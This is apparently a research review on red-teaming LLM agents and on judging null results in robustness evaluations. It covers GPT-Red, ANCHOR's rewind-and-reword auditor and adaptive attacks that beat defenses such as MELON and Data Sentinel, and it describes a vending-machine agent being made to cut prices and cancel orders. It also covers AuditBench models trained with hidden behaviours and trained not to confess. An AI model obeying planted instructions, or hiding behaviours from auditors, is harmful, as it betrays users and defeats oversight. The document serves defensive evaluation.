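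But when the insertion point is preset, the measured success rate applies only if the agent reads the text. If a planted web page works 80% of the time when the agent opens it, but the agent opens it in only one session out of ten, the attack works in 8% of sessions. A real attacker would also have to get the agent to read the text.

Credit assignment is easier because GPT-Red, like the smaller trained attackers, submits a single text. However, it may make dozens of decisions before submitting it, such as which idea to test, how to read a transcript and when to stop. A single reward at the end has to cover all of them, so some of the noise from long episodes reappears in the attacker's own session. OpenAI's paper doesn't describe a method for dividing the reward among those decisions. Within the session, GPT-Red can still use the results of each query to choose its next draft, without any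 change to its weights.

### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a public prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Training explains only part of that gap. According to OpenAI's paper, GPT-5.5 without special training did about as well as the human testers when it could not query the target, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions in a footnote that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

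In another comparison, by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than automated search. On a selected subset of agent tasks and defenses, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and try again. A task counted as solved even if nearly everyone failed it, so neither contest gives a general ranking of people and machines.

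OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live agent that runs a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs, an outside company, built the agent. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then attacked the real system. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real agent.

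In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red could work on the scenarios in any order and apply what it learned from one to the next. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. The test resembles a long search more closely than the contest did, but again OpenAI doesn't say how many steps the coding agent took.

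OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and says the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. A direct injection is a message to the model that tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as an order to keep a number secret. The model doesn't have to read planted text in the middle of a long task, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks in agent episodes.

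OpenAI reports that less than 4% of the attacks GPT-Red hid in tool results succeeded against GPT-5.6 in the recreated contest. The company notes that real attackers would succeed less often, because the test left out protections outside the model. On harder collections that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These collections included coding tasks, an area OpenAI had excluded entirely, and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. Some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous tasks or scoring errors.

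The paper's text doesn't give the lengths of the target's episodes, a numerical limit on GPT-Red's queries (it describes them only as limited), or success rates by number of steps. Readers therefore can't work out how much compute a successful attack takes or whether the success rate falls as episodes get longer. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and attempts to get forbidden content from a chatbot.

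### Tests by other researchers

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-Red tests because the company has released neither the model nor the full training method. The best independent check is the small curriculum-trained attacker of Yin and colleagues. They also tested it on AgentDojo, whose tasks it had not been trained on. One version succeeded in 41.7% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Luna, and in 72.5% of cases at least one of ten attempts worked. Another version reached 10.4% and 29.9% on the same measures against GPT-5.6-Terra. A standard fixed attack and the untrained attacker both scored zero.

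These figures do not contradict OpenAI's, because the tasks and attackers were different and the 0.05% is for another model, Sol. But the results for Luna and Terra show that a developer can't assume one model's robustness extends to others with the same version number.

The attacker also worked against a newer version of the model it was trained to attack. Yin and colleagues trained it against Muse-Spark-1.2, where it succeeded in 61.9% of single attempts. Without further training, it succeeded in 45.4% of single attempts against Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant to prompt injection. Meta's update seems to have helped only a little.

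Nasr and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that adaptive attacks work. In October 2025, their team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations broke 12 defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%. Other people had developed most of the defenses. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring.

But their study doesn't show that trained attackers can handle agent episodes. They attacked eight of the defenses in AgentDojo, using people and an evolutionary search in which one language model proposed changes and another gave feedback. The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, which had allowed only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. It succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time and compares its tool calls, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew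 how MELON worked.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the other four defenses, in tests without tool calls. For each case, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, revising its text after seeing each reply and score. Running 160 attempts against the office agent would cost $320. The attacker succeeded every time against two of the defenses and 98% of the time against a third, RPO. Against the fourth, it made the model perform the attacker's chosen task with over 80% accuracy.

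They also call current gradient attacks unreliable, but they offer little evidence for this. They tested GCG only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as the trained attacker. The later comparison by Hofer and colleagues better supports their claim for agents.

### A trained auditor in long conversations

Unlike the attackers described so far, the auditor in *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) has to manage an agent through a long piece of work. It plays a malicious user of a command-line agent, which writes code and runs commands with little supervision. Song and Qi based the auditor's goals on crimes described in US court records. The requests come openly from the user rather than through a prompt injection, so the test measures whether the agent refuses to help.

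The auditor plans a list of smaller tasks, gives them to the agent one at a time, and can read the files the agent produces. If the agent refuses, the auditor restores the last successful version of the work and tries another approach, such as splitting or rewording the task. These conversations can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, so another step summarizes them in under 10,000.

Returning to an earlier point makes long attacks much easier. Suppose a project needs eight tasks and the agent accepts each request 20% of the time. Without retries, all eight succeed only about once in 390,000 projects. With up to ten independent tries at each task, the auditor finishes

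$$\left(1 - 0.8^{10}\right)^8 \approx 40\%$$

of projects. Real retries are less independent than this, since an agent that objects to one wording will often object to the next. A malicious user can restart a session or restore old files, but someone who has planted a text in an email can't rewind the victim's agent.

Song and Qi tested eight models on 30 tasks each, and all eight eventually complied. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every request when asked directly, and still refused 81% of the time when a trained model reworded the requests but had only one turn. The full auditor took an average of 19.7 turns, and at most 38, to get it to comply, compared with about four or five for the open models. These are the auditor's turns, and each can trigger many tool calls.

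The researchers used reinforcement learning only to train a model that rewrites single requests, which is a smaller role than the phrase "trained auditor" suggests. No part of the training used the result of a long episode. The reward gave a weight of 0.4 to avoiding a refusal, 0.5 to keeping the original meaning and 0.1 to correct formatting, so the model got useful scores long before any project was finished.

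An experiment on ten tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows what the parts contributed:

- The full auditor completed all ten tasks in an average of 8.3 turns.
- Without the rewriting step, it still completed all ten but needed 15.8 turns.
- Without its set of strategies for responding to refusals, it completed two.
- With an untrained model in charge, it completed none because the model refused to plan the crimes.

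Training therefore made the auditor willing to attack and helped it work faster, while the strategies around the model got it past most refusals. *ANCHOR*'s lay summary attributes the agents' compliance to safety training designed for short chats. That is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the agents' training.

The finding of no refusals also needs some caution. A language model simulated the results of the agents' applications, so a project completed in the simulation may not have worked outside it. Another model judged the transcripts, and it counted two of GPT-5.2's runs as refusals until the researchers inspected them and decided that the agent had produced the harmful material under harmless-sounding labels.

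### Attacks and failures these systems do not search for

GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool result or one set of files, so it can't plant a harmless-looking note in an email at step 5 and then a text on a web page at step 40 that makes sense only to an agent that has read the note. A 60-step episode has 1,770 ways to choose two steps for such texts and 34,220 ways to choose three, not counting the possible wordings. Each text could also fail on its own, in which case a search that tests them separately would discard both.

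GPT-Red also doesn't choose when the agent reads its text. CODEL comes closer by searching over insertion turns, but like GPT-Red, it plants only one text per episode.

Researchers have also paid little attention to attacks that build up slowly over a session. For example, an outsider could exchange ordinary emails with an office agent for weeks before asking for something it shouldn't send. GPT-Red has some training on attacks over several turns, though less than on single texts. Song and Qi's auditor adapts over many turns, but it speaks as the user, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. An outsider would have less authority and see only the agent's replies, not its files.

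None of these searches cover failures that occur without planted text. GPT-Red is rewarded when a defender carries out a goal that the training program has specified, and ANCHOR's auditor asks for the harmful work directly. Neither system is designed to find the circumstances that lead an agent to, for example, charge the wrong credit card during an honest task. To train an attacker to find such failures, a developer would have to reward it for building ordinary-looking situations in which the agent misbehaves.

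## What does it mean when a search finds nothing?

Suppose a tester plants texts in 3,000 episodes of the office agent, at a cost of 6,000 dollars, and the agent never does what any of them asks. This null result could mean that the agent resists prompt injection, but there are other explanations:

- The optimizer is weak. Some texts would work, but this method doesn't find them.
- The budget was too small. The same optimizer would have succeeded after 30,000 episodes.
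- The agent never read the texts, for example because it finished its task before opening the email.

A faulty success check can produce the same zero. The score can't distinguish between these cases, so the tester needs to know how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. Call that probability $s$, the sensitivity of the search, and let $\pi$ be the probability, judged before the search, that a failure exists. If the search raises no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

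$$P(\text{failure exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi = 50\%$, a null result lowers the probability only to 47% when the search has 10% sensitivity, but to 9% when it has 90% sensitivity.

### Obfuscated gradients in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers learned this through repeated mistakes. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, keeping every change within a fixed limit.

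Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They describe three forms of the problem and a way around each:

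- Shattered gradients come from a step that has no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The cleaned image is almost the same as the original, so the attacker runs the filter normally but ignores it when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the long computation.

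Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason: (1) a single gradient step works better than many, (2) an attack without gradients beats one with them, (3) random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, (4) raising the limit on changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate, and (5) the attack fails on some images even with no limit.

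Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs don't cover every case. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) takes a more direct approach, with automatic tests for six ways the optimization itself can go wrong.

### How far the parallel holds for agents

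A long agent episode has all three problems: tool calls shatter the gradient, sampling tokens makes it random, and the chain of computation is very long. Every tool-using agent has these problems, including agents that are easy to fool, so a failed gradient attack on a whole episode is almost no evidence of robustness. Two of the warning signs also appeared when Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B. When GPT-5 wrote the texts, TAP beat GCG even though TAP didn't use the model's weights, and random token replacements did about as well as gradient-guided ones.

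The workarounds mostly don't carry over. An attacker can ignore an image filter because its output resembles its input, but a mail server's reply doesn't resemble the request. Averaging over random draws fails for a different reason. If a defense applies a random transformation $t$ to an image $x$ before the classifier's loss $f$ is computed, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

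because the choice of $t$ doesn't depend on $x$. In an agent episode, the planted text affects which histories occur, so the tester needs the score-function identity instead.

Text also lacks a natural limit like the one on pixel changes. Image researchers can test an attack by removing that limit, because any classifier must fail if the attacker can change the image freely. That test doesn't carry over to agents, which may refuse even a direct request. As a partial substitute, a tester can have the user openly ask for a harmless version of the action, such as sending a dummy file to a test address. If the success check doesn't register the action, the setup is broken. A tester can also relax the limits on the attack and check that it succeeds more often, as GCG did when Pandya and colleagues gave it more tokens to adjust.

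Much the same happened with Data Sentinel, a detector for planted instructions, as with the image defenses. Its developers tested it with GCG and reported that it missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, it got past the detector in every case. For most of the 12 defenses they broke, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, often measured against fixed collections of old attacks. The history of image defenses is therefore relevant even where no gradient is involved, because a defense can look strong against any method that wasn't designed to beat it.

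### The rule of three

Even a null result from a weak search puts a limit on something. If each of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

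$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 runs produce no successes, the rule of three lets the tester say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%.

That rate is an average over the texts this search would generate, and the best text may succeed far more often. If one in 10,000 of the search's texts worked every time, 3,000 runs with different texts would still have a 74% chance of missing all of them. In experiments by Yin, Jin and colleagues, an attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra, so the rule would put its success rate below about 0.17%. After training against another model and then against Terra, it succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts on the full benchmark. The 0.17% limit may have been correct for the attacker before this training, but it did not apply afterwards.

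The rule also requires independent runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 300 texts tried ten times each, and that each text either always works or never does. The repeats then add no information, and the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of such texts work. If an optimizer produced the texts by revising earlier ones, they may share the same flaw, which leaves even less independent evidence.

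Medical researchers use the rule when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. Researchers testing an agent can easily report the number of runs, but it takes more work to establish whether the success check would have detected a failure and whether the agent ever got far enough to fail.

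### Planted text that the agent never reached

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how an attack's success depends on where in the episode the agent encounters it. GPT-4o-mini performed 20 simulated office tasks with a fixed attack text planted in the result of one of the first five tool calls. The agent had at most five turns, and each task ran once per position. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a tool call that takes an action.

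The success rate was 60% at the first tool call, then 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. The counts behind these percentages suggest an explanation other than the agent becoming immune after three tool calls.

| Tool call with the text | Succeeded | Reached but not obeyed | Never reached | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
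| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

All 20 tasks needed at most three tools, so the last two positions lay beyond the normal end of the episode. The agent stopped before the fourth position in 16 runs and before the fifth in 19. Rashidi gives a 95% interval of 0% to 16.1% for no successes in 20 runs, but that interval is for the chance that the agent both reaches the text and obeys it. Only the four runs that reached the fourth position can measure the agent's resistance there. The approximation $3/n$ is too rough for so few runs, but solving $(1-p)^4 = 0.05$ exactly gives an upper limit of 53% on the chance that the agent obeys a text it reaches. An agent that obeyed half of the texts planted at that position could therefore have produced no successes in those four runs.

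Early stopping also explains most of the drop between the first and second positions. The agent reached the text in 90% of runs at the first position and 35% at the second. If, after reaching the text, it had obeyed 67% of the time at the second position, as it did at the first, the success rate there would have been $0.35 \times 0.67 \approx 23\%$, close to the measured 20%. On the four file-stealing tasks, where the agent usually had to open a document with its second tool, the attack succeeded twice at the first position and three times at the second.

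There is a hint of real resistance at the third position, where the agent obeyed in only 2 of the 7 runs that reached the text. Rashidi suggests that earlier, ordinary tool results may keep the agent focused on its task. But if position made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 would still arise about 18% of the time. Rashidi also acknowledges that the runs that got that far had a different mix of tasks.

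Even the count of runs that reached the text is approximate, because Rashidi inferred it from the number of tool calls. In five combinations of task and position, a software error kept the text from being delivered at all. A tester who didn't check for delivery could have recorded those runs as successful resistance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had no failures at any position, but at the first position it made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs. The other 11 runs suggest real resistance, but they are compatible with a success rate of up to 24%. These runs also used fixed texts rather than a search. On GPT-4o-mini, success at the first position ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the style of the text, although samples of 20 are too small to show which styles work better.

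Rashidi recommends filtering at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successes occurred. That share depends on how short the tasks were. An agent that needs 60 tool calls would read many more unfiltered results.

### Planting known failures

To measure sensitivity directly, a tester can put a failure into the target and see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image defenses. For each test image, their method works as follows:

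1. Generate some images with small changes and others with changes at the allowed limit.
2. Keep the defended classifier except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Every image at the limit is now a known adversarial example.
3. Run the original attack on the modified classifier and record whether it finds an adversarial example.
4. Try a similar number of random changes, to see how hard the test is.

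The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Later work had already broken nine of those defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that stronger attacks break the other two. The test would therefore have exposed most of the bad evaluations before anyone invented a better attack.

A developer could do something similar with an agent by fine-tuning a copy to obey planted instructions in one narrow situation, such as emails about a changed meeting. The tools, the program and the length of the episodes would stay the same. The developer would first confirm the failure with a text the optimizer never sees, then run the full search. Texts written without a search would serve as the random control. If they expose the failure as often as the optimizer does, the planted failure is too easy to find to be a good test of the optimizer.

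Many agents also have a separate monitor that blocks suspicious actions. Zimmermann and colleagues had the same problem with image defenses that include a detector, because an attack could pass the test while ignoring the detector. They added a second test in which the attack has to trigger the detector on purpose, so an attack that passes both must be taking the detector into account.

### AuditBench

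*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted failures on a larger scale. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. They confirmed that every version showed its behavior more often than the original model did.

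An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. Every run had a behavior to find, so the investigator missed it in almost two-thirds of them.

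Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for the gap.

The first is that the investigator underused good tools. One tool had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which can reveal what the target learned in training. The investigator never called it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and the investigator's success rate stayed at about 35%. When another model wrote many varied prompts for the same tool and returned all the results, the rate rose to 58.0%, the highest of any setup.

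Tools could also distract the investigator. When it had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the target about a third as often. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

Finally, the investigator sometimes had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Some summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behavior, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

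A log that contains the evidence is therefore not enough to support a claim that an agent is safe. Sensitivity tests have to include whatever reads and interprets the log.

Sensitivity also varied with how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A tester who had used only the easiest type would have greatly overestimated the investigator's sensitivity. AuditBench's target models only chat, so success rates could be higher or lower for investigations of long tool-using episodes.

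### Longer episodes and larger budgets

Planted failures can also show whether a search fails because the episode is long. For example, a known text might make the office agent leak a file 40% of the time in a ten-step task. The tester could add ordinary work to make versions with 20, 40 and 80 steps, while ensuring that the agent still has to open the email and can still leak the file. Rashidi proposes related experiments that use longer chains of tools or add neutral results before the planted text.

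At each length, the tester measures how often the known text works and how often a fresh search finds any text that works. Suppose nine of ten searches succeed at 10 steps, but only two of ten succeed at 80. If the known text still works 40% of the time at 80 steps, the search has become weaker. If the known text also stops working, the agent may have become harder to fool, but the tester has to search for a text that suits the longer task before concluding anything about robustness.

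Plotting the success rate against the number of episodes helps show whether a search had found most of what it could or stopped too soon. If a search breaks 2% of cases after 300 episodes, 4% after 600 and 8% after 1,200, the final figure mainly reflects when the search stopped. A curve that levels off suggests that this optimizer has little more to find, but another might still do better.

A curve that stays at zero is harder to interpret, because the agent may be robust or the attacker may be stuck in a cold start. Running the search on the modified agent with the planted failure helps distinguish the two. If the curve rises after 500 episodes on that agent, a flat line after 5,000 on the original is much stronger evidence of robustness than it would be if the planted failure also took 5,000 episodes to find.

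### Comparison with skilled people

People can show that a null result is false by succeeding where the search failed. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people broke all of the selected cases that the automated search had missed (31%), so each had a working attack. They also produced 69 successful attacks against MELON and 123 against the detectors' strictest setting.

Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defense in the system, since a null result from people who don't know the defenses is also weak evidence. Human testers have limits too, and GPT-Red beat them in OpenAI's recreated contest. Withstanding both human testers and an automated attacker is stronger evidence that an agent is secure than withstanding either alone, particularly if the two tend to find different attacks.

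### The value of a checked null result

Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defense robust and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient. A null result can still help a developer decide whether to release an agent, and it should influence that decision more when the search's sensitivity is known.

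Suppose a search of the office agent finds 18 of 20 planted failures and then finds nothing in the original agent. If the chance of a comparable failure was 50% before the search, and the search has 90% sensitivity, the chance that one remains is about 9%. With only 20 planted failures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which puts the remaining chance between 3% and 23%, still well below 50%.

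The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that planted failures are comparable to natural ones. Developers plant failures they can think of, but the failures they worry about most may be ones they can't. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors added by narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually during ordinary training. A search's sensitivity to planted failures therefore probably overestimates its sensitivity to natural ones. Planting many kinds of failures, including some that the search usually misses, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

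The image research includes a null result that lasted. Athalye and colleagues found two defenses free of obfuscated gradients. One was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks optimized against it. Its developers had run tests for all five warning signs, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims. The defended classifier was only 47% accurate under attack on a standard set of small images. But four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues still described adversarial training and its variants as the only defenses without mathematical guarantees that had held up over time.
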